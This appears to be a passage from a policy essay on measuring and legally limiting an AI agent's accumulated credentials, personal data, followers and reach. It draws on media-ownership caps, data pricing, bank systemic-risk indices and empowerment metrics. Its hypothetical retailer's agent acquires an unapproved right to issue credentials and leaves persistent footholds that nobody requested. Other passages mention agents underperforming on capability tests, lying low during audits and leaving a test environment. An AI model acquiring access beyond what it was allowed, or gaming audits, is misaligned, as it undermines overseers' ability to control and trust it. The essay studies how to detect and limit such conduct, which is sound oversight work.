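The cap is a cruder measure of influence than the Diversity Index, but it has fared better in court. In 2002, an appeals court ruled that the FCC hadn't adequately justified keeping an earlier cap of 35 percent. A legislature often doesn't have to explain its numbers the way an agency usually does. After Congress set the cap at 39 percent itself and exempted it from the FCC's periodic reviews, the *Prometheus* court dismissed the challenges to it as moot.

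### Whether AI assistants count as news sources

Surveys have begun to count AI assistants. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025* found that 7 percent of respondents, and 15 percent of those under 25, used AI chatbots for news each week. The assistants' legal status is less settled, because the European Media Freedom Act defines a media service partly by editorial responsibility, and a general-purpose assistant doesn't easily fit that definition. A merger assessment can still consider an assistant as part of the online environment.

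The *Prometheus* court's reasoning could support either counting an AI assistant as a media outlet or excluding it. The court refused to count websites that merely republished a newspaper's stories, and an assistant that summarises those stories adds no independent reporting. But the court also described media outlets as bringing news together and judging what is interesting or important, and an assistant does both when it picks three stories out of fifty.

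The best solution for an audit is to record two references, one for the newspaper that produced the story and one for the assistant that selected it, and to total them separately. This extends Ofcom's distinction between brands and producers. The auditor would need the assistant's logs as well as surveys, because people may not remember or even see which newspaper an answer came from.

### Weights, availability and effect

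The FCC based its weights for different media on a survey, while the KEK relied on argument. Survey weights are easier to defend, but they depend heavily on the question asked. Consumer Reports' *Key arguments for rejecting the FCC order* (2013) uses survey results to argue that the FCC gave local newspapers half the weight they deserved, and the Internet and radio more than three times what they deserved.

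Consumer Reports was campaigning against the order, and some of its examples need checking. For example, it says that a New York company with three radio stations outweighed the New York Times. In the FCC's table, that company has 1.2 percent, more than the newspaper's 1.0 percent but less than the 1.4 percent for the Times company as a whole.

Bavaria's media regulator, BLM, later used weights based on data. Its *MedienVielfaltsMonitor* (2014) gives Springer 26.9 percent of the newspaper "opinion market" and converts this into a share of all media using a weight based on people's answers about which media matter to them. This is better than choosing two-thirds after a discussion, but those answers still don't show what changed people's minds.

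A different mistake is to count what is available instead of what people use. The FCC did this when it gave every station an equal share. The KEK came closer to measuring use by counting newspaper sales, but TNS Infratest points out that sales don't show how many people read each copy or how much of it they read. Counting an agent's followers, or the accounts it runs, would be a similar mistake.

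Even perfect data on media use wouldn't measure its effect on opinion. German audience shares, for example, give an hour of a feature film the same weight as an hour of news. Common ownership also doesn't guarantee a common message. An FCC study of ten jointly owned newspaper and television combinations during the 2000 presidential campaign found that the newspaper and the station had noticeably different political slants in half of them, although critics pointed out that the study had no control group. Agents might be more uniform than newsrooms if they run on the same model and instructions, but an auditor should check their messages before assuming so.

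The measures that have lasted are simpler, combining a published share of one measurable thing with room for judgement about the rest. Germany's 30 percent presumption outlived the KEK's conversion table, and Ofcom still uses its percentage as evidence. These measures identify companies that deserve a closer look, but they leave the problem of measuring influence unsolved. A number is much easier to defend as a reason to examine a company than as a measure of its power.

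### A formula for agents that could survive in court

Suppose a regulator scored agents by giving one point for each newsletter subscriber, three for each social follower and ten for each chat user. This formula would repeat most of the earlier mistakes. The regulator would have no evidence for the weights, and the score would include subscribers who never open the newsletter and count a person three times if she uses all three channels.

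A better formula would use one unit for every channel, such as the share of a defined population's attention that goes to the deployer's agents. It would count each person once and rely on what people actually read or discussed. If the regulator wants a chat to count for more than a post, it should cite experiments that compare the two and publish the result for a range of plausible weights. A deployer that exceeds the threshold under all of them has little reason to dispute the exact weight. If it exceeds the threshold under only some, the regulator should rely on other evidence.

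The regulator also has to treat similar sources alike. If it excludes a newspaper's automatic summaries because they contain no original reporting, it needs a reason to include an agent's summaries of the same articles. Before adopting the formula, it should publish the method and data for comment and test the formula on familiar cases. A month of public comment would probably have led a regulator to drop a table that ranked a college station above a national newspaper.

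Next, the regulator should rank the test cases by score and check that no permitted case scores higher than a prohibited one. In the FCC's five-station markets, this check would have immediately revealed the conflict between the scores of 393 and 376. The regulator may have good reasons for an exception, but it has to write them down.

The legislature should set the main threshold and state whether the regulator may act below it. The KEK's experience suggests that even a careful calculation can fail if the statute doesn't clearly allow it. Crossing the threshold should create a presumption that the deployer can rebut. During a flood, for example, a city's emergency agent might receive 40 percent of residents' attention for a week. The city could show that the agent only relayed official warnings, and the regulator would have to explain any decision to restrict the agent anyway.

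## Putting a money price on access, data and followers

The weights that regulators gave to newspapers and television stations were hard to defend, and a limit covering credentials, data and audiences together would need many more weights. Pricing everything in dollars seems to avoid this problem. A regulator could price each of an agent's holdings, add its cash and cap the total. Companies already put dollar values on brands, software and customer lists, so the idea isn't far-fetched.

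Suppose the cap on an agent's holdings is $100,000. At $0.12 per customer record, the lowest price a Duke University team paid for data on named people, the agent could hold records on about 833,000 people. At $160 per record, an estimate of what a stolen record costs the company that lost it, the agent could hold records on only 625 people, which a neighbourhood shop's customer list could exceed.

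### Three ways to value an asset

IFRS 13, the international accounting standard on fair value, recognises three approaches. The market approach uses the prices that buyers pay for similar assets. The cost approach uses what it would cost to replace the asset today, with a deduction for wear or obsolescence. The income approach adds up the income the owner expects from the asset and counts later income for less:

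value = income in year 1 / (1 + r) + income in year 2 / (1 + r)² + ...,

where r is the discount rate, the yearly return the owner could get elsewhere.

For a used delivery van, the three methods usually give similar answers. Suppose similar vans sell for $20,000, a replacement would cost $22,000 after a deduction for wear, and the van will earn $8,000 a year for three more years. At a discount rate of 10 percent, that income is worth about $19,900 today. The figures are close partly because vans are easy to buy and sell. If a van earned far more than it cost, companies would buy more vans until the gap shrank.

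### The price of a credential

Some access has a list price. If a weather service sells API keys for $50 a month, a prepaid key with six months left is worth about $300 to a company that would otherwise buy one. Keys to the retailer's mailbox or booking system have no list price because nobody sells them.

The methods can give very different values for the same credential. The one that the retailer's agent acquired on 22 March, which can issue other credentials, has no lawful market price. Its replacement cost is perhaps $1, for the minute an administrator would need to create another. Its expected income depends on who has it. The retailer already controls the system, so it gains no extra income from the credential. A thief with a 10 percent chance of using it to divert $200,000 in refunds might value it at $20,000.

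The prices criminals ask for stolen logins are poor evidence of what the logins are worth. Nobody may have paid the asking price, and the seller may have sold the same login to other people or know that it no longer works.

### What brokers charge for personal data

Data brokers in the United States legally collect and sell information about people. Sherman, Barton and colleagues (2023), in *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel*, contacted 12 American brokers and bought eight lists from three of them. Every list identified individuals. For three of the purchases, the team used a .asia web domain and an internet address in Singapore.

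| Broker | What the list included | Buyer's domain | People | Price per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Contact details and branch of the military | U.S. | 5,000 | $0.20 |
| 3 | Contact details of friends and family | U.S. | 5,000 | $0.20 |
| 3 | Contact details and health conditions | U.S. | 15,000 | About $0.22 |
| 3 | Contact details with mobile number | .asia | 5,000 | $0.32 |
| 4 | Contact details with mobile number | U.S. | 5,000 | $0.125 |
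| 4 | The same, plus age, home value, interest in gambling and more | .asia | 5,000 | $0.12 |
| 6 | Contact details, politics, religion, net worth, credit rating and more | U.S. | 4,951 | $0.213 |
| 6 | Contact details, religion, net worth, children's ages and more | .asia | 5,048 | $0.25 |

The prices barely reflect how sensitive the data is. Broker 3 charged about two cents more per person for a list with health conditions than for one without, a ratio of 1.1. The American bulk-data rule implies a sensitivity weight for health data ten times that for identifying data. Broker 3 may have discounted the larger order, which would hide part of the difference. But Broker 4 charged slightly less for a list with many more details than for a less detailed list of the same size.

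The $0.12 is therefore a real price, though it comes from the cheapest of eight purchases in a 2023 study, and the people on the lists were soldiers and veterans rather than shoppers. The retailer's 60,000 records are worth $7,200 at that price and $19,200 at the highest price the team paid. Other brokers advertised data on military personnel for as little as $0.01 per person in much larger orders.

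### What it costs to produce the data

Government statisticians now have to value data too. The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international standard for measures such as GDP, treats data as an asset that organisations invest in. Most organisations produce their own data, so there is usually no sale price to use. The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft of the relevant chapter, therefore values such data at its cost of production, including the cost of planning, collecting and recording it. The draft excludes data that a company generates as a by-product and gets no direct benefit from.

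In *Toward Economics Statistics On*, Santiago Calderón (2026) explains how the US Bureau of Economic Analysis applies this method. For each occupation, the bureau multiplies the number of employees by their average pay and by the share of their time spent producing data. It adds up the results and multiplies the total by a factor that covers other costs, such as equipment and purchased services. The bureau assumes that data-entry workers spend 90 percent of their time producing data, database administrators 60 percent and software developers 10 percent.

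Suppose the retailer spent a year building its customer file with one data-entry worker on $40,000 and one database administrator on $100,000, and that other costs double the total. The file is then worth

(40,000 × 0.9 + 100,000 × 0.6) × 2 = $192,000,

or $3.20 per customer.

The bureau's experimental estimates put American investment in such data at $875 billion in 2024 and the value of the existing stock at $1,966 billion. Treating data as an asset raises estimated average annual economic growth from 2002 to 2024 by 0.07 percentage points. The method suits that purpose because it relies on wages and employment, which statisticians already measure.

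Replacement cost works much less well for setting a limit on agents. The retailer's agent copied the finished file in seconds, for less than a cent of computing. The replacement cost is therefore $192,000 if the auditor assumes the original is gone and almost nothing if she assumes it is still there to copy.

The value also falls with age. The bureau writes off a third of the remaining value each year, based on an average life of five years. That is also the default in the draft of the Eurostat-IMF task team's *Handbook on measuring data in the System of National Accounts*. After five years, the retailer's file would be worth about $25,300, though a customer's date of birth would be as useful to an identity thief as it was at the start.

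### What a breach costs the company

The $160 comes from IBM's 2025 report on data breaches, as cited by BigID, which sells data-security software. Other summaries of the same edition give different figures for a customer record: American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach* gives $179, and ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* gives $166. BigID gives $166 only for breaches involving "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use without their employer's approval. That may explain the ASIS figure, but not the $179. A regulator should check the number in IBM's own report before putting it in a rule. Using $179 instead of $160 raises the retailer's total only from $9.6 million to $10.7 million, so the choice between them matters less than the method.

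IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million. It covers 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. These figures are a vendor's estimates. The Ponemon Institute carries out the research, but IBM, which sells security products and services, sponsors, analyses and publishes it, according to Claims Journal's *Cost of a Data Breach Reaches Record $5 Million on Average* (2026).

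Most of that money is the company's own loss. About 63 percent of it is lost business or spending on detecting and escalating the breach, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). If a breach exposes a customer's medical history and she loses a job over it, the company's cost includes her lost wages only if she wins compensation.

The cost per record also probably falls as breaches get larger, because a company may need the same investigators and lawyers for 5,000 records as for 50,000. BigID assumes instead that the cost doubles when the number of records doubles, since it multiplies $160 by 50,000 records to get $8 million.

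As a rough check, IBM's *India Records Its Highest Average Cost of a Data Breach* (2026) reports an average cost of 255 million rupees and an average size of 39,500 records, or about 6,460 rupees per record. At 90 rupees to the dollar, that is about $72, less than half of $160. Costs in India may differ for other reasons, such as lower wages, so this doesn't show that $160 is wrong for other countries.

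### Fake accounts and real followers

Replacing an audience costs very different amounts depending on whether the replacements have to be people. Before opening an account, most online platforms text a code to check that a person is signing up. Vendors sell ways around this check, and *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced a Cambridge index that tracks what they charge in 197 countries. The table uses average prices for the year to July 2025 from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The last column applies these prices to the 50,000 followers of the retailer's agent.

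| Country of registration | Price of one verification | 50,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $246,500 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $162,000 |
| United States | $0.26 | $13,000 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $5,000 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $4,000 |

A fake account costs about 60 times as much in Japan as in Russia, but the accounts don't differ that much in what they can do. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID requirements. On Facebook, someone can register an account in a country where accounts are cheap and use it to post about an election elsewhere.

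The price of the same account can also change over time. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, fake accounts became 12 percent more expensive on Telegram and 15 percent more expensive on WhatsApp. The researchers found no similar pattern for Facebook or Instagram. An agent that already had Telegram or WhatsApp accounts could therefore exceed a dollar cap without acquiring anything.

Real followers cost more to replace. If the retailer would have to spend $1 on advertising to attract each one, replacing all 50,000 would cost $50,000. The income method might produce a similar figure. If posts to the followers bring in $18,000 of extra profit a year for three years, the audience is worth about $44,800 at a discount rate of 10 percent.

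But that income comes from sales, and the agent also used the account to campaign for a new warehouse. If the warehouse is worth $5 million to the retailer and the posts raise the chance of approval by one percentage point, the followers are worth another $50,000. To a company that doesn't want a warehouse, the same followers would be worth $50,000 less.

### Why better data would not close the gap

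| Basis | Per record | 60,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest advertised broker price, for much larger orders | $0.01 | $600 |
| Lowest price the Duke team paid | $0.12 | $7,200 |
| Highest price the Duke team paid | $0.32 | $19,200 |
| Cost of production (invented) | $3.20 | $192,000 |
| Average breach in India, 2026, at 90 rupees to the dollar | About $72 | About $4.3 million |
| Vendor's breach-cost estimate, 2025, as BigID gives it | $160 | $9.6 million |

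The vendor's estimate is about 1,330 times the lowest price the Duke team paid. More research could make each row more accurate, but the rows would still disagree, because a broker's price is what one more copy is worth to a buyer, while a breach cost is what the company loses when somebody steals the data.

Neither includes most of the harm to the people listed in the file. Sherman and colleagues warn that a buyer could use data on soldiers to blackmail them or target them with information campaigns. The soldiers take no part in the sale, so the broker has no reason to charge more when the risk to them is greater.

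A broker can also sell the same record many times. If 1,333 buyers each pay $0.12 for it, the broker earns about $160 from one person's data. But the price of each copy is likely to fall as more sellers get the data. If it fell from $0.12 to $0.01, the agent could hold twelve times as many people's records under the same cap, and each of those people could still suffer the same harm.

Better price surveys would help only a little with illegal markets. These markets often have few buyers and sellers, so one large order can move the price, and a cheated buyer can't go to court. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large provider's service worked 21 percent of the time and another's worked over 90 percent of the time. If both charged the same price, a working account would cost more than four times as much from the first provider.

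Some of the most important access is never for sale. No hospital sells the administrator password to its patient records, and the planning officer who advises on the warehouse doesn't sell her trust. If an auditor had to price every entry, they would have to make up a figure for these or write zero, and writing zero would be the worse mistake.

The value of a holding also depends on what its holder can do. A password for a factory's control system is worth little to an agent that can't operate the machinery. A model update that gave the agent this ability could suddenly make the same password valuable.

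A single cap would also let an agent swap one holding for another at these prices. The retailer's agent could delete 8,334 customer records, valued at $0.12 each, to make room for 1,000 more credentials like the one from 22 March, valued at their replacement cost of $1 each.

### A rough price as a floor or a trigger for review

A price that is too rough for a cap can still be useful as a minimum. An agent with records on a million people has at least $120,000 worth of data at $0.12 each, the lowest price the Duke team paid. That exceeds a $100,000 cap, so the deployer gains little by arguing about the method. But an agent below the cap at that price may still have data that could do enormous damage.

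American courts have used a floor of this kind for credentials. In *Onyesoh* and *Popovski*, two cases on stolen card numbers, federal sentencing guidelines set the loss at no less than $500 per card. Prosecutors therefore didn't have to estimate what each number was worth, but the rule could also assign large losses to useless data. The 500 expired numbers in *Onyesoh* would have counted as a $250,000 loss. A floor for agents should therefore use the credential count, which leaves out expired tokens and lists issuing rights separately.

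A regulator could use the higher estimates to decide when an auditor should review an agent more closely. Suppose a review is due when a breach of an agent's customer data would cost more than $5 million, at $160 per record. The retailer's agent would have been below that level on 1 March, when its 20,000 records came to $3.2 million, and above it on 31 March, at $9.6 million. The review would probably have found the health details and the unapproved issuing right. The estimate doesn't have to be precise, because a false alarm would take up some staff time at the retailer but wouldn't stop the agent from working.

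The regulator would have to fix the price in advance, so that an agent crossed the threshold only when its holdings changed, not when market prices did. But at a fixed $160 per record, a $5 million threshold is equivalent to one of 31,250 people. The rule would be clearer if it gave the number of people, and nobody would have to defend the $160. Fixed prices for several kinds of holding would act as weights, which the regulator would have to justify like any others.

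Dollar figures make more sense where somebody has paid or may have to pay. If an agent buys a data set, its ledger should show the purchase price. A regulator that requires deployers to carry insurance could use breach costs to decide how much coverage they need, because that insurance covers the company's own loss, among other things.

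## Turning the counts into a legal limit

A limit on an agent's holdings has to cover things counted in different units, such as outcomes, credentials, people and footholds. A legislature could set a separate limit for each, or combine the counts in a weighted index, as a dollar cap combines different assets using their prices as weights. It could also look for a single measure of the whole agent, or have an auditor review any agent whose holdings grow quickly.

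### How the weights decide the result

Suppose the limits are 30 credentials and 50,000 followers. Agent A, which is the retailer's agent on 31 March, has 9 credentials and 50,000 followers. Agent B has 30 credentials and 1,000 followers. Both comply with separate limits, since neither exceeds one. An index instead scores each holding as a share of its limit and takes a weighted average:

score = w × (credentials / 30) + (1 − w) × (followers / 50,000),

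where w is the weight on credentials.

| | Equal weights | 80 percent on credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 1.00 = 0.65 | 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.44 |
| Agent B | 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.51 | 0.8 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.80 |

A regulator that reviews every agent scoring above 0.6 would review only A under the first weights and only B under the second. The two agents score the same when w is about 0.58, and there is no evidence about whether w should be higher or lower than that.

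The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) points out that equal weights are still weights and can disguise a lack of evidence. The limits also act as weights. If the follower limit were 100,000, equal weights would give A 0.40 and B about 0.51, which reverses the order again.

Weights also determine how much of one count an agent can trade for another. With equal weights, giving up 1,667 followers makes room for one more credential. An agent with no followers could have 60 credentials and score only 1.00, although a separate limit on credentials would stop it at 30. The handbook also describes geometric averages, which multiply the shares instead of adding them and make such trades harder for countries with low scores. That may suit a ranking in which high scores are good, but it would not work in a limit, because an agent with 10,000 credentials and no followers would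 score zero.

Separate limits have a different weakness, since an agent can come close to several at once without exceeding any. An agent with 29 credentials and 49,000 followers complies with both limits, although it has nearly as many credentials as B and nearly as many followers as A. An index would catch this agent, which scores 0.97 with equal weights. A regulator can also catch it without weights, by reviewing any agent above 80 percent of two or more limits.

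### How bank regulators use both

American bank regulation combines the two methods. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), which proposes revisions to the rules for the largest banks, describes the current ones. Some thresholds apply separately, so a bank faces stricter standards if it has either at least $700 billion in assets or at least $75 billion in cross-border activity.

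The index identifies banks whose failure could damage the global financial system. It has five equally weighted categories: size, connections to other institutions, complexity, cross-border activity and how hard the bank's services would be to replace. For each indicator, the bank divides its amount by a global total, then multiplies the result by the indicator's weight and by 10,000. A bank with 2 percent of every total scores 200 points, and the cut-off is 130.

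An index is easier to defend for banks than it would be for agents. Most of the indicators for banks are amounts of money, so they share a unit. A bank that crosses 130 points also only has to maintain extra capital, starting at 1 percent and rising in steps with its score, so a badly chosen weight makes its business more expensive but doesn't prohibit it. For agents, regulators could reasonably use an index to choose which ones to examine more closely, but they should base a ban on a limit for one kind of holding.

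### Empowerment, a single measure for the whole agent

A single measure would avoid the choice of weights. The best-known candidate is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, define as the amount of control an agent has over what it will later perceive. They treat the agent's actions as a message and the later state of its sensors as the message received. Empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the actions can carry:

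empowerment = the maximum, over all choices of p(a), of I(A; S),

I(A; S) = the sum over all a and s of p(a) × p(s|a) × log₂( p(s|a) / p(s) ).

Here p(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, p(s|a) is the probability that state s follows that action, and p(s) is the overall probability of s. The formula takes the maximum over all possible mixes of actions, so the result doesn't depend on which actions the agent usually takes.

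Suppose the retailer's agent has two actions, switching a sale banner on or off, and can see the website afterwards. If the switch always works, the best mix is to choose each action half the time. Each state then has an overall probability of 0.5 but is certain once the agent has acted, so empowerment is log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit. If the banner stays off whatever the agent does, empowerment is zero, as *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) notes for any case in which every action leads to the same next state. If the website does the opposite of what the agent chose 10 percent of the time, the result is

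0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.53 bits.

When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is log₂ of the number of results the agent can tell apart. An agent that can choose among 16 banner colours has 4 bits of empowerment, while an agent that can keep or delete a hospital's patient records has 1. A limit of 3 bits would ban the agent that chooses banner colours and allow the one that can delete patient records.

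*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves a more general version of this problem. It compares a person's empowerment with her ability to attain the goals she might have. An assistant that maximises her empowerment can choose an interface full of irrelevant options over one that lets her attain every goal. In the paper's simulations of random environments, the measures compared were correlated but agreed on the best situation only about half the time.

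Klyubin and colleagues' definition also leaves out anything the agent can't perceive. If the retailer's agent publishes posts but never sees how readers respond, its effect on readers doesn't count toward its empowerment, though a regulator may care about that effect most.

### An estimate for language-model agents

The formula is impractical for most real agents because nobody can list every state of a website. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) presents a method, first released in 2025, for agents that work through text. The program, EELMA, converts what the agent reads and does into lists of numbers. It then learns to predict what the agent will see later, once from the current page alone and once from the page and the agent's action. The more the action improves the prediction, the higher the score.

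EELMA leaves out the maximum and uses the actions the agent actually takes. An administrator password the agent never uses therefore adds nothing to the score, but a count of holdings would include it.

Song and colleagues first tried EELMA on two puzzles for which they could calculate the right answer, and its ranking of states closely matched the calculated one (correlations of 0.80 to 0.94). They then compared the scores with task reward, which is higher when an agent succeeds in fewer steps. The web tests used four models on replicas of real types of website, and the customer-service tests used three sizes of one model.

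| Test | Relationship between estimated empowerment and reward |
|---|---|
| Code-hosting, forum and shop-administration sites | Rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 |
| Shopping site | Flat |
| All four sites pooled | 0.39 |
| Airline customer service | Same order: 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 from the smallest model to the largest |
| Retail customer service | Reversed |

In the retail test, the smaller models invented tool calls, and EELMA scored the many different error messages they received as control. On the forum site, one model left the test environment for outside web pages in 43 of 106 runs, which raised its score without helping it complete the tasks. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for true empowerment. A language model given the definition and the data overestimated empowerment by a factor of 10 to 25, so an auditor can't avoid these problems by asking one for a score.

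In a version of the shop-administration site where agents had to find a password and log in, typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. An auditor could use jumps in the score to decide which moments in a long log to read first.

The measure isn't ready to be written into law. The score changes with the test site, the estimator and the agent's behaviour, so a deployer could lower it by having the agent do little during the test. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that it doesn't capture indirect influence on what others believe or decide. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) adds that empowerment takes a lot of computation to estimate in complex settings, and that approximating it can make the number harder to interpret. For access alone, a regulator would do better to use the share of declared outcomes that are possible, since anyone can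 read the list of outcomes.

### Growth that leads to a review

A regulator can also act on growth. In March the number of people in the retailer's files tripled and its followers increased more than sixfold. Either change is a good reason to ask what happened, even if both totals are within their limits.

A trigger might be a rise of more than 50 percent in a month. A percentage alone would flag an agent that went from one credential to two, so the rule also needs a minimum increase, such as 10 credentials or 10,000 people. The auditor should also compare each count with the figure at the last review, because an audience that grew by 40 percent every month would never set off the trigger, although it would be 57 times as large after a year.

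Growth can have an innocent explanation, such as a shop's Christmas season. A review lets the deployer give that explanation while the agent keeps working.

### The retailer's statement for 31 March

The sample rule below sets a separate limit for each kind of holding and adds growth triggers. The auditor marks a line as met only if the highest figure the evidence supports is within the limit, and as broken only if the confirmed figure exceeds it. Otherwise, the auditor marks it as undecided.

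A high confidence grade means the auditor reproduced the figure or found it in a record the retailer can't edit. Medium means the figure comes from a sample or a test that could have missed something. Low means it depends on the retailer's own records. All the figures and limits are invented.

| Line | 1 March | 31 March | Confidence | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes the agent can achieve alone, confirmed by testing | 6 of 40 | 12 of 40 | Medium | 15 | Met |
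| Valid credentials at any one time | 5 | At least 9 | High for the 9, low for the total | 30 | Undecided |
| Unapproved issuing rights | 0 | 1 | High | 0 | Broken |
| People in stored data, weighted by sensitivity | 20,000 | 78,000 | Medium | 100,000 | Met |
| Footholds over 7 days old that nobody requested | 0 | 2 | High for the 2, low for the total | 0 | Broken |
| People reached in the month | Not measured | 12,000 to 16,900 | Medium | 50,000 | Met |
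| Decision-makers contacted | 0 | 1, with 15 emails | High for the emails; influence unknown | None, but the retailer must disclose them | Met |

The retailer has broken the rule on two lines, and the auditor can establish that without settling the others. The same agent, called agent A in the earlier example, scored 0.65 or 0.44 depending on the weights, so it would have stayed under an index cap of 1.00 either way. Adding issuing rights and footholds to the index would change that result only if their weights were large enough to outweigh the agent's low scores elsewhere.

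The upper figure for reach includes all the bots and duplicates and counts each of the 900 support chats as a new person. It is still far below 50,000, so the retailer and the auditor have no reason to argue about bots. The result for stored data is less certain. If the regulator's list treated purchases that reveal health conditions as health data, the total would be 105,000 and the retailer would have exceeded that limit too.

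The credential line is undecided because the agent may have used its issuing right to create more than 21 credentials that nobody has found. A rule should give deployers a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, to settle an undecided line, and treat the line as broken if they don't. Otherwise, keeping poor records would be the easiest way to comply.

### Attempts to get around the rule

**Splitting.** If the retailer replaced its agent with ten smaller ones, the grouping tests would count them as one unit unless they were separate. Ten separate agents could have 300 credentials in total, but the rule would still limit somebody who hijacked one agent to 30. The regulator would see all 300 in the total for everything the retailer runs.

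**Renting access.** Suppose the agent pays a mailing company $40 to send its message to 200,000 people. The agent never has the address list and gains no followers. A limit on followers wouldn't cover this, but all 200,000 recipients would count toward the limit on reach. If the agent rents a tool that can act for it in another system, the auditor counts the outcomes the tool makes possible for as long as the rental lasts. She shouldn't count what the agent could rent but hasn't, because any agent with a payment card could then exceed the limit. The agent's spending limit has to cover the risk of further rentals.

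A limit should also cover what an agent holds through other people. The freelancer who does whatever the agent tells him to by email already counts as part of its access. Likewise, if the retailer pays twenty people to repost every message, their readers count towards its reach. A customer who shares a post because she likes it doesn't add to the figure. Secret arrangements are the hardest to find because they may not appear in either party's records. Payments and regular messages are probably the best clues. The penalty for hiding an arrangement should be higher than the penalty for exceeding a limit.

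**Clearing stocks before the count.** The Basel Committee, an international committee of bank supervisors, reports in *Global systemically important banks* (2024) that banks temporarily shrink some holdings at the end of the year to lower their scores. Investment Executive describes a study in which a few EU banks appeared to have avoided designation altogether in some years. GFMA, IIF and ISDA, three industry associations whose members benefit from lower scores, told the Committee that the evidence wasn't robust.

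The Basel Committee proposed using daily averages for stocks, starting in 2027, and leaving flows as yearly totals. Its assessment still used year-end data (Basel Committee, 2025). Averages would work less well for agents, as two invented 30-day patterns show.

| Credentials held | Count on the last day | Average | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 for 29 days, then 10 | 10 | 58.3 | 60 |
| 10 for 29 days, with 60 for one day in the middle | 10 | 11.7 | 60 |

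An average shows the first pattern but almost hides the second, and an agent may need only a day to do serious damage. In SIFMA's *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rule*, financial trade groups make the opposite objection, that daily figures for derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset) would overstate amounts that build up briefly between routine clean-ups. That may be fair for derivatives, but a limit should catch even a brief build-up of credentials. The rule should therefore use the peak for credentials and footholds, the 12-month peak for stored data and the highest month for reach. Measuring access takes a fresh test each time, so the auditor has to rely on tests on unannounced dates.

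### What the rule costs honest deployers

The bicycle-hire shop is a good test of the rule because nobody there has tried to evade anything. It has a handful of credentials, 6,000 customer records and 4,000 subscribers, all far below the limits. But it would break the rule on the same two lines as the retailer. Its reminder script has kept running since the promotion ended, and its agent could create a second booking key that would still work after the first stopped working.

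The owner should get a warning for the script. If she removes it within two weeks of learning about it, she should pay no penalty, provided it didn't let the agent regain access. The booking key is harder to deal with, because the shop's software may offer only keys that can create other keys. A regulator could require software vendors to offer keys without that power, instead of exempting such products, and wait until those keys exist before applying the zero limit to small firms.

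Record-keeping requirements can also depend on size. The Basel Committee considered requiring daily averages only from banks near or above the threshold, with monthly or quarterly figures from the rest. Similarly, a deployer below half of every numerical limit could file one short statement a year, subject to random checks. Larger deployers would need a continuous credential register and an outside auditor.

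A sharp limit can be unfair to a firm just above it. If the limit is 30 credentials, the 31st adds little risk but makes the agent unlawful. Bank supervisors call this a cliff effect, and the Federal Reserve's proposal would reduce it for the largest banks. For agents, the first few credentials over the limit could require a written reason, and a larger excess could require permission in advance. Unapproved rights to issue credentials should keep their sharp limit of zero, because one is enough to make the credential count unreliable.

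### When a more capable agent has the same holdings

A fixed limit can go out of date even if the counts don't change, because a more capable agent can do more with the same holdings. Song and colleagues' experiments support this. Their three airline agents had the same tools, but the one using the largest model had the highest estimated empowerment. In the login test, the password was on the same page for every agent. GPT-4o got in on 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step, but it failed without that memory, as did a smaller model.

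A regulator could multiply every count by a capability score, so that nine credentials counted as 18 for an agent twice as capable, but this would require an agreed scale of capability, and none exists. A model might also deliberately do badly on a capability test. A score for the model alone would be misleading too, because in the login test one step of memory made the difference between failure and success.

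It is more practical to repeat the audit whenever the deployer changes the model, its memory or its tools. When testing access, the auditor should also try the strongest model she can get, even if the deployer uses a weaker one. The result shows what the installation would allow after an upgrade, so the next model is less likely to make that result obsolete. A ban on unapproved issuing rights needs no adjustment, because zero is already the strictest limit.

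The other numbers should expire unless the regulator renews them. The Federal Reserve fixed some of the weights in its bank rules in 2015 and promised to re-evaluate the framework periodically. According to *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* (2026), from the Financial Services Forum, a trade group for large banks, it didn't do so until this year, although it had proposed other revisions in 2023. The Federal Reserve now wants to adjust the weights every year for economic growth and inflation.

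No measure like inflation exists for adjusting agents' limits automatically, and it isn't clear whether the limits should rise or fall. More capable agents can do more harm with 30 credentials, which is a reason to lower the limit, but they can also do more legitimate work, which may require more credentials. The legislature could therefore fix the list of holdings and the limits set at zero, and let the regulator reset the other limits each year within a stated range, after publishing its tests. If a new limit is lower than what an agent already has, its deployer should get time to comply, since the agent hasn't acquired anything new.
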